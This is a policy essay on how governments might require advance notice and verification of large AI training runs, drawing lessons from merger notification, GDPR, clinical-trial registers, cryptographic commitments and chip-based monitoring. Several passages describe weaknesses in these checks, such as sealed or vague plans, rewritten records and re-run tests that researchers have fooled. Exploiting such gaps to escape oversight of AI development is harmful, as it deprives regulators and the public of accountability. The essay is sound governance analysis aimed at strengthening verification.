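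Scher and Thiergart's chip-hour accounting applies the same idea to computing, but inspectors would learn less from it. A complete account of chip-hours shows how much computing took place, but not which abilities a model gained. Chips also hold no trace comparable to uranium dust once their memories are cleared. Most importantly, a thief or dishonest operator can copy a model without removing the original, so copying leaves no shortage in the way that removing uranium from a plant does.

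The purpose of computing is also hard to infer from its quantity. Eight kilograms of nerve agent is far too much for testing masks, but 10^25 operations could be a reasonable amount for training either a coding assistant or a model that attacks computer networks. Similarly, inspectors at Fordow confirmed that the plant matched its declared design, but the IAEA still had questions about what Iran had intended it for.

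A voluntary system like the test ban's would be even weaker for computing. States can make notice of mine blasts voluntary because the monitoring network would probably detect any underground nuclear test of more than about 100 tonnes, even if no one had announced an explosion. Satellites can find a large data centre, but no comparable network detects a training run inside it. Without a compulsory declaration, other governments might never know there was a run to ask about.

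Biological weapons may be a closer comparison, because the treaty that bans them has no inspections and much of the relevant research has peaceful uses. Chalmers and Wingo recount that in 1997 Cuba accused the United States of having spread a crop pest from an aircraft the previous year. The US government replied that the pilot had only released smoke to make himself visible. It produced the flight manifest and argued that the aircraft's spray tanks had been full of fuel. After a formal meeting of 81 member states and further written submissions, the officials in charge did not reach a definitive conclusion, citing the technical complexity of the subject and the time that had passed since the flight.

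## What happened in other fields when notice rules changed?

Governments can control a risky activity by setting rules before anyone begins it, or they can leave people free to act and make them pay for any harm they cause. According to *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

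Liability has an advantage over rules set in advance when a company understands its risks better than officials do, because the company can choose precautions that suit its own case. The advantage shrinks if the harm could exceed the company's assets or if victims can't tell who caused it, since the company then expects to pay for only part of the damage. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for rules set in advance.

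Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put most of this into a formula. A company spends x on precautions, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). The accident would cause harm h. Society does best if the company minimises x + p(x) × h. But if victims sue only with probability q, and the company's assets are y, it will instead minimise:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

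Suppose an accident would cost $400 million and that spending x million dollars on precautions reduces its probability to 1/(1 + x). The best choice for society is to spend $19 million, which reduces the probability to 5%. A company that expects victims to sue only a quarter of the time will spend $9 million, leaving the probability at 10%. A company that is certain to be sued but has only $100 million will make the same choice.

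A regulator could require every company to spend $19 million, but it may not know which companies are dangerous. If one company could cause $100 million of harm and another $700 million, the average is still $400 million, but the first should spend $9 million and the second about $25 million. Shavell found that it is generally best to combine a modest standard for everyone with liability, which pushes the riskier companies to spend more. If liability is very weak, it adds nothing to the standard.

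Shavell compared safety standards with liability. His four questions also help in comparing advance notice with later explanation, although a notice sets no safety standard and an explanation doesn't make a developer pay for anything. An AI developer knows its own training run better than any official, which favours leaving decisions to the developer and asking about them later. But a stolen model could do more damage than the developer can pay for, and victims might never trace the damage to that model. Both possibilities favour giving an authority information early. Administrative costs favour asking later, because fewer developers have to answer.

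Early information can also benefit the companies that supply it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer, who build on Shavell's work, argue that society may gain from learning in advance how risky firms are and setting safety standards to match. Firms that comply could then face lower penalties, or sometimes no liability, and would be less likely to give up useful innovations for fear of lawsuits. AI developers would have more reason to file detailed notices if the law gave them some protection in return.

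### Mergers that no longer needed notice

For decades, some American companies merged quietly and combined their operations before antitrust officials found out, hoping that nobody could then separate them. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes how Congress responded to these "midnight mergers" in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Companies planning a large enough merger must now notify the government and wait, usually 10 to 30 days, before closing the deal. Officials who learn of an AI training run late face a similar difficulty if the developer has already used the new model to help build the next one.

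In February 2001, an amendment to the act abruptly raised the main size threshold for notification from $10–15 million to $50 million. The economist Thomas Wollmann used this change to measure the effect of notice in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), comparing newly exempt mergers with larger ones that required notice both before and after. The amendment did not change the legal test for an unlawful merger, and officials could still challenge unreported deals.

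The table gives yearly averages from *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018), leaving out 2001 itself.

| | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Still covered, 1994–2000 | Still covered, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Completed mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |

Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell by about 93%, compared with 13% for larger mergers. The count of 12 investigations is approximate because Wollmann could not observe how many unreported mergers the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had investigated. He instead doubled the figure for the Justice Department, which shares the work. Even if the true count were three times as high, investigations would have fallen by more than three-quarters.

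The number of mergers fell among both the newly exempt deals and the larger ones, so the totals alone do not show whether companies took advantage of the exemption. Wollmann therefore separated mergers within an industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, from all other mergers. Among the newly exempt deals, the two kinds rose and fell together before 2001, but afterwards mergers within an industry became much more common relative to the rest. The larger deals showed no such change. By this comparison, the amendment led to about 324 additional mergers within industries each year.

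Wollmann also checked whether unusual deals had produced the result. The estimate was 235 a year without mergers worth more than $150 million, and 241 without the software industry. He describes both sets of results as close to the original, but these counts are about a quarter lower. Each is still more than four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Companies had apparently avoided some mergers because they expected officials to see them. An authority that counted only the mergers it had stopped would therefore have underestimated the effect of notice. Similarly, if developers gave up some training runs to avoid announcing them, those runs would not appear in a register of notices.

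The evidence that these mergers did harm is weaker. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study did not establish how the mergers affected competition. Wollmann had counted mergers between companies with the same industry code, and two waste collectors can share a code without competing for customers. The amount of business involved was also modest nationally. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) puts it at over $50 billion in ten years, or about 0.2% of one year's revenue in the sectors that Wollmann studied.

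His later work on kidney dialysis answers part of the objection. Patients need dialysis close to home, so even a small merger can leave them with little choice. Microeconomic Insights reports that exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced benefits of roughly $2 billion at a cost of $10 million, but this is an estimate for one industry in which small mergers do unusual damage.

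### What companies stopped telling anyone

Officials can learn about a merger from the press, customers or competitors, so they may still find out about one that is exempt from notice. After 2001, however, companies also became less open with the public. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann examined more than 123,000 deals and found that about 60% had no published price. The numbers of deals with and without a published price had followed similar trends before the amendment, but by 2011 the number without one had grown by nearly 50% relative to the number with one.

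Companies may not bother to publish the price of an insignificant deal. Wollmann tested that explanation using the annual reports of listed companies, which must state their total cash spending on acquisitions. If a company spent $40 million in a year and made only one acquisition, the price must have been $40 million. Most of the hidden prices he could work out were between about $10 million and $100 million. Most of these deals would have required notice under the original rules. Lawyers had also been warning clients that publicly announcing an unreported deal could draw attention to it.

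Similarly, an AI developer that does not have to declare a training run might also stop mentioning the size of its models in public, and inspectors would lose both sources of information. A training run is already easier to hide than a merger, because there is no change of ownership for customers to notice and no supplier has to sign a contract with a different company.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far companies adjusted deals to stay below the threshold. Wollmann notes that the law forbids this. He found 12 deals priced just under $50 million, 293 at exactly $50 million and 19 just over it, but these counts are hard to interpret because parties like round numbers. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found an abnormal number of deals structured to narrowly avoid review. Many involved private companies and contracts that left more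 discretion over how to value the deal. AI developers also have some discretion in estimating compute, since the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of 30%.

In February 2020, the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose all their acquisitions of the previous decade, including those too small to require advance notice. The report, published 18 months later, gave officials a much more complete record, but some of the deals were by then about ten years old. A regulator that asked about training runs on that schedule would learn about models long after companies had replaced them.

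The FTC has also required prior approval in response to bad conduct. In 2021, it restored an old practice of making companies that pursue anticompetitive mergers get the agency's approval for later deals in the same market for at least ten years. An AI law could similarly require only notice from most developers, but require those that had started an undeclared run or filed a false notice to get permission for their next run.

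The 2001 amendment shows the risk of keeping a power to investigate while giving up the notices that tell officials when to use it. If legislators raise a compute threshold over time, as Belfield suggests, they should not expect a general right to ask questions to make up for the lost notices. They could require a short annual list of runs just below the threshold, which would be less burdensome than a full notice for each run.

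### Why Europe stopped collecting notices of data processing

The EU moved in the opposite direction with personal data because lawmakers decided they had asked for too many notices. Under Article 18 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, organisations had to notify their national authority before processing personal data by computer. Article 19 required them to state the purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any planned transfers outside the EU and, in general terms, their security measures. The authority kept a public register of the notices.

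Governments could exempt low-risk processing, and authorities had to examine especially risky plans before they went ahead. The duty still covered a great many ordinary activities. By the mid-2010s, the British register had more than 400,000 entries. Many listed standard purposes, such as "staff administration" or "accounts and records", that would apply to almost any shop or school. An official who later suspected an organisation of misusing its customers' data would have learned very little from its entry.

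When the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, lawmakers wrote in Recital 89 that the general duty to notify had created administrative and financial burdens but had not always improved the protection of personal data. They called for replacing "indiscriminate general notification obligations" with procedures focused on processing likely to create a high risk.

When the European Commission proposed the reform in 2012, it estimated that notifications cost businesses €130 million a year, though it had an interest in presenting the reform as a saving. That is about €6.50 for each of the EU's roughly 20 million businesses, but the cost varied widely. Many businesses were exempt or never filed, while an international company might have had to file in a dozen countries, each with its own rules. Even a small cost is hard to justify if nobody uses the information.

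Evidence on compliance is mostly impressionistic. In its first report on the directive, in 2003, the Commission described compliance with the whole directive, not only the duty to notify, as "very patchy". It blamed this partly on authorities' lack of resources and organisations' belief that they were unlikely to get caught. Nobody compared a group that still had to file with one that did not, as Wollmann did, so the abolition of notices in 2018 does not show what authorities lost.

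The GDPR still relies partly on advance statements. Organisations have to decide on specific purposes before they collect data, and they normally have to tell the people concerned what those purposes are. Most no longer send the purposes to an authority. Instead, under Article 30, they keep a record of their processing, including its purposes, and show it to the authority on request. Under the 2016 text, organisations with fewer than 250 staff are exempt from keeping this record unless their processing is risky, regular or involves sensitive data such as health records.

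An authority that asks for a record can compare it with what the organisation told its customers at the time. It cannot rely on the record alone, because Article 30 does not require organisations to file a dated copy with anyone or keep earlier versions. An organisation that expects an investigation could rewrite an inconvenient purpose before handing the record over. An AI developer's records would have the same weakness, and if a model were used only inside the company, there might be no customer statements to check them against.

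Article 35 requires the organisation to assess the risks of high-risk processing before it starts. The assessment must describe the planned processing and its purposes, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and say how the organisation will reduce the risks. If the risk would still be high, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the authority before it starts. When the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases, and can suspend the deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its ordinary powers to forbid the processing.

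This concentrates officials' time on a few plans, but the organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high enough to require consultation. An organisation that wants to avoid an eight-week delay has a reason to conclude that its safeguards are adequate. Failing to consult can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the authority first has to find out about the processing. A compute threshold leaves less to the developer's judgement because chip-hours are easier to measure than risks to people's rights.

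The experience with data protection is a good argument against requiring notice of every fine-tuning job on a few rented chips, but a much weaker one against requiring notice of the largest runs. BIS expected its proposed AI reporting rule to affect at most 15 companies, and even a small office could read every notice from that many. If a treaty lowered the threshold so far that university departments had to file, the inspecting body would begin to have the same problem as the data protection authorities.

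### Clinical trials and the outcome named in advance

A clinical trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. If researchers choose which result to emphasise after seeing all of them, they can present a useless drug as a success. With 20 independent measures and the usual 5% significance level, a useless drug has a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck alone. Researchers therefore name a primary outcome, the one by which they will judge the treatment, and enter it in a public register.

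The US government opened such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required registration before the first patient enrols as a condition of publication. US law is less strict, as a 2007 statute gives the sponsor of a covered trial until 21 days after the first patient enrols to register. This delay matters less than it would for a large training run, because trials usually take months or years to produce results, while a fast cluster can finish a training run within 21 days.

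In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for the effect of registration in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

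The two researchers considered other explanations, but the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry-funded trials were no more likely to report a benefit. Of the 25 later trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If the researchers running those trials had been free to choose their primary outcome at the end, they might have reported many more successes.

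This is suggestive, but the effect of registration is almost impossible to separate from the effect of the date in these trials. Cardiovascular care also improved over the period, which left new treatments less room to help. Large trials take years, so those published soon after 2000 had begun before ClinicalTrials.gov existed and could not have been registered there in advance. Some other change, such as stricter planning by the funding agency, may explain part of the difference. Kaplan and Irvin wrote only that registration and clearer reporting standards may have contributed. Their study covered 55 trials from one agency, which is not enough to determine how large that contribution was.

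### Checking the registered plan against the paper

The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, tested whether researchers reported the outcomes they had named in advance. The team checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (Goldacre et al., 2019, *COMPare*). They compared each paper with the trial's protocol, or detailed plan, if a version from before the trial was public, and otherwise with its registry entry. All five journals had endorsed a standard requiring authors to report every planned outcome and explain any changes.

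Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that the team thought needed correcting. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. The registers were already public and the journals had promised to uphold the standard, but authors, reviewers and editors let most of these changes pass.

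The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials as the papers appeared. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Some editors objected to the project as a whole. The editors of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that COMPare relied too heavily on initial registry entries, which are often vague, outdated or wrong, and ignored later amendments and unpublished protocols. A researcher who had changed an outcome measure for a good reason, before seeing any results, could therefore look guilty of misreporting.

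The editors have a point about blame, because a count of discrepancies does not separate harmless changes from attempts to hide a failed drug. In the earlier probability example, too, most mismatches came from honest developers whose plans had changed. But COMPare was right to ask for changes to appear in print. The standard that the journals had endorsed required authors to declare changes in the paper itself, and a reader who sees only an altered outcome cannot tell whether the change had a good reason.

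Medical registers provide weak evidence that naming an outcome in advance improves conduct, and stronger evidence that people will depart from a registered plan if nobody checks. A register of training runs would have the same problem if officials filed the notices and opened them only after a scandal. Chemical weapons inspectors avoid this problem by comparing a plant's plan with its later output during routine visits. An inspecting body could do the same for large training runs soon after each one ends, while logs and staff memories are fresh.

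An inspecting body would also need the power to act on a mismatch. COMPare could only write letters, and the journals did not publish 35 of them. The inspecting body could require the developer to correct its notice by a deadline and to give the date and reason for each change, supported by documents from before the change.

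## Can a plan be fixed in advance without being revealed?

A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to fix the wording of a plan on a given date while keeping the plan secret. This would help with one of the main objections to advance notice, that anyone who reads a notice learns when, where and on what scale a company will train. A competitor could use that information to time its own releases, and a spy would learn which building was about to hold a valuable new model. A register of notices from every developer would be a better target for theft than any one company. Under the BIS proposal, companies would have sent their notices by email.

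### Legal promises of secrecy

US companies would have relied on section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. It covers information that the president deems confidential, or for which a company requests confidential treatment. Officials may not disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that wilfully fails to report.

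Under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission and national authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to delete could be a problem if the Commission wanted to use an old notice as evidence, though it could argue that it needed to keep the text in case of a dispute.

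The list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish could also reveal plans. If it included a model still in training, competitors would learn that the model existed and that its total compute would probably exceed 10^25 operations. To protect trade secrets, the Commission could presumably wait to list the model until its release, though the Act does not say so.

A company that trusts the authority and the courts may find these promises good enough. A rival government probably won't, because the officials who would have to prosecute a leak might have ordered it. An international body would have a similar problem if its inspectors came from the states they inspected. Punishing someone after a leak doesn't make the information secret again.

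States may worry less about revealing their data centres than about revealing what runs in them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats declarations of who owns chips as less sensitive than declarations of how the chips are used, which would include model weights, data and code. It points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### How a commitment works

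The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. For the September run on 10,000 H100s, the developer and inspectors would take five steps:

1. The developer writes the plan, including the building, the dates, the compute and the purpose.
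2. It adds a long random string and keeps both secret.
3. It computes the hash of the two together: h = Hash(random string, plan).
4. It deposits h with the inspecting body, which records the date, say 25 August.
5. If inspectors later raise an anomaly, the developer hands over the plan and the random string. The inspectors compute the hash themselves and check that it matches the deposit.

A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn the plan from the hash. It is binding if the developer cannot later produce a different plan that matches the same hash.

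The random string keeps the plan hidden. Without it, a spy could hash possible plans until one matched. With 100 possible buildings, 365 start dates, 100 sizes and 1,000 purposes, there are 3.65 billion combinations, which an ordinary computer could try in about an hour. A random string of 256 bits makes such a search infeasible.

To break the binding property, a developer would have to find two texts with the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, a brute-force search takes about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 10^19 years at a trillion attempts a second. But hash functions can become unsafe. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. States could guard against this by combining two functions, one chosen by each side, so that the commitment stays binding as long as either function is secure.

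### The escrow for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) contains the most fully worked-out design for a treaty. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of disarmament talks. North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to target those sites if the talks failed. Under the proposed escrow, North Korea would hand over a single hash that committed it to the complete list, then reveal the sites one at a time.

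The design places a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over North Korea. The country would seal one entry for every point, although it probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare. Most entries would be for points with no site, so an outsider could not count the sites.

A computer then hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree, and here it has 18 levels. To reveal one site, North Korea would supply its entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. The United States could recalculate the root and confirm that the entry had been there from the start, without learning anything about the other sites.

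North Korea could also open each entry in stages. The outer part would give the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, along with a hash of the inner part. The inner part would list the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, and could stay sealed until shortly before an inspection. Each entry would also contain a random number supplied by the inspectors, to show that North Korea sealed the entry after receiving it. An inventory goes out of date, so inspectors need to know that it is recent. This matters less for a training plan, because inspectors mainly need to know that the plan came before the run.

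The escrow would prevent North Korea from changing its list, but inspectors would still have to check whether it was true and complete. If the United States suspected activity at a particular place, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would show whether it had declared a site there. The two sides could schedule a later inspection of a declared site, but inspectors would have to visit an undeclared one. Philippe and colleagues note that confidence would grow faster if the United States could pick sites at random, though North Korea might prefer to start with those already known.

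Others have proposed similar systems for nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a "Warhead Passport" for tracking individual warheads. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests that a state could use sealed declarations and satellite images to show that randomly chosen missile silos are empty.

### Sealed plans for blocks of compute

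An AI agreement could replace the points on the map with blocks of compute, such as 1,000 chips for one week. The data centre with 10,000 chips would have ten blocks a week, or 520 a year. Before each week, the operator would seal one plan for every block, including idle ones, and deposit a single root hash. A cloud company could include a plan its customer had already sealed, without reading it.

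Each block must have exactly one sealed plan. If a developer could deposit five plans for the same block, it could open whichever one fitted the inspectors' findings, and so still choose its explanation after the fact. A tree with one place per block prevents this, as long as the inspecting body accepts only one tree for each week. A developer that changes its plans could deposit a replacement before the week begins, and the inspecting body would keep the old tree. The rule must also penalise refusing to open a plan at least as heavily as depositing a false one. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide could claim to have lost the random string.

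Sealing a plan makes anomalies harder to spot. Inspectors who find chips busy throughout September cannot compare that activity with a plan they can't read. They would have to rely on a general limit, a tip from an employee, or plans opened at random. If 10% of the year's 520 plans were false and inspectors opened 26, they would have about a 94% chance of picking at least one false plan, but only a 5% chance if just one plan were false.

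A sealed plan also gives an authority no time to act, because the authority learns nothing from it until the developer opens it. Sealing a vague plan doesn't make it more specific, either.

Drafters could reduce all three problems by having developers disclose the compute and dates and seal only the purpose, data and method. Developers would give the sealed information on a form with fixed questions. Inspectors could then compare the disclosed figures with the machines' records, and opening sealed forms at random would expose developers that answered vaguely. But rivals who saw the disclosed part would learn the timing and scale of each run. That is probably acceptable when a company files with its own government. Two hostile states might insist on sealing everything, and would then have to accept more random openings.

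### Comparing an opened plan with the records

Opening a plan proves what the developer wrote and when, but not whether it was true. To check that, inspectors need records that the developer could not have rewritten later. Shavit (2023) proposed three ways to collect them in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory and store a hash of the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the training data, the settings and saved states of the unfinished model. Governments would track who owned the chips so that inspectors could examine a random sample.

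The sample could be fairly small for a large run. Suppose a rule limits training to about 10^25 operations, and a company with 100,000 H100s trains a model with twice that amount. It spreads the second half over a year, using only 314 of its chips at full rated speed. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of those 314 will save at least one in any 30 days. The chance that a single inspection finds an incriminating copy is therefore about 0.3%, and 771 inspections a year would find at least one with 90% probability:

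1 − (1 − 0.00298)^771 = 0.90

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide for runs of this size, even if each chip were three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

He also suggested that a chip could store a hash of the training settings and data at the start of a run. The developer would have to choose these before it knew when the chip would save a copy of the weights or what those weights would be, so it could not easily fit a false plan to the result. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, where much of the data does not exist until the model produces it, but a developer could still store a hash of its method for generating the data.

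A verifier can check the transcript by re-running randomly chosen stretches of it. Small differences in hardware behavior mean the results will rarely match the saved states exactly, so the verifier has to allow some error. For the September run, the saved states would show whether the model had 200 billion parameters, as the plan said, and the re-run would test whether the company used the declared data and method. Neither would show whether the company meant to sell the model as a coding assistant.

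The developer could keep its data private from the inspectors by loading the files into a cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection. The cluster would check the files against the deposited hashes, repeat the chosen stretches, and report only whether the checks succeeded. Some AI chips also have security features intended to let two parties run an agreed program without revealing their data to each other. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the UK AI Security Institute has used these features in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined, but current versions are likely to be hackable.

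Shavit acknowledged that researchers had already fooled early versions of the re-running test and that nobody had a method that was both efficient and provably secure. He also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or simulating the climate, so governments would have to exempt some chips from saving copies.

### What researchers have tested since

Liu and Sharma built a system, described in *Training Witnesses* (2026), that writes a signed record of every training update and re-runs a random sample of them. They designed it to make scientific results more trustworthy, but it could also be used to test a stated purpose. If a plan ruled out training on genetic sequences, for example, a verifier with access to the data could check whether a particular sequence had been used.

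The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When the system re-ran 1% of updates, it caught almost every attempt to substitute enough training data to matter. It made training the largest model take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. If the September run took 19% longer, it would need another 1.4 million chip-hours, costing about $2.7 million at $2 an hour. Shavit had warned that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than 20%. The system also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter one piece of software, and a government with skilled hackers would test that assumption much more severely than a university laboratory would.

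Each saved state of a large model can take up terabytes, and *SciCheck* (2026) reduces how much of this data a developer has to store. After each pass through the training data, the developer deposits a hash of the saved states. A random draw then decides which stretches the verifier will re-run, and the developer can delete the data for the rest. This suits routine checks but not a dispute that begins months later, because the developer may already have lawfully deleted the records for the week that inspectors suspect.

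Tests of the electric-current monitor described earlier have also given good results on a small scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used 23.4 hours of recordings from a single chip. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 800,000 false alarms in September. The estimate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be very different, but a usable system would have to combine readings from many chips before calling an inspector. Flawed reference recordings could also cause the monitor to miss hidden training without any warning.

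Other techniques are still designs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes all the data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later choose some of the hashes and require the operator to produce the original data to check against them. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would find at least one misreported record with 96% probability. The device would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not detect the work itself. The designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

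Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a trusted cluster, because they let a developer prove mathematically that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the method can work for the largest models. But *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and difficult to use at scale. Liu and Sharma cite a proof system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and the model in the September plan would be 20,000 times larger.

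| Technique | What it could show about a plan | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a plan | The developer has not changed the text since depositing it | Standard cryptography, ready to use |
| Escrow with one entry per site or block | The developer deposited one plan for each block | Detailed design for nuclear sites |
| Saved states and partial re-running | The model came from the declared data and method | Tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
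| Electric-current monitor | A chip did only the declared kind of work | Test on one chip |
| Hashes of data-centre traffic | Data entering and leaving matches the declared work | Design only |
| Copies of weights saved by chips | A chip took part in the declared run | Proposal that needs secure chip software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The training followed the declared method, without revealing the data | Too costly for routine use on large models |

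Researchers disagree about how soon states could rely on such checks. Ansari finds that the techniques most needed for a treaty are the least mature. He cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be widely adopted. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, more optimistically, that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. The answer depends partly on how much access states will allow. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology, but a state that wants to keep its plans sealed may also object to foreign inspectors in its data centres.

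A national regulator could start accepting sealed statements of purpose now, and open them when it had a reason to ask. It does not need a cluster that two hostile governments trust, because it can order a company to keep its saved states and logs, and can then read the files and question the company's engineers itself.
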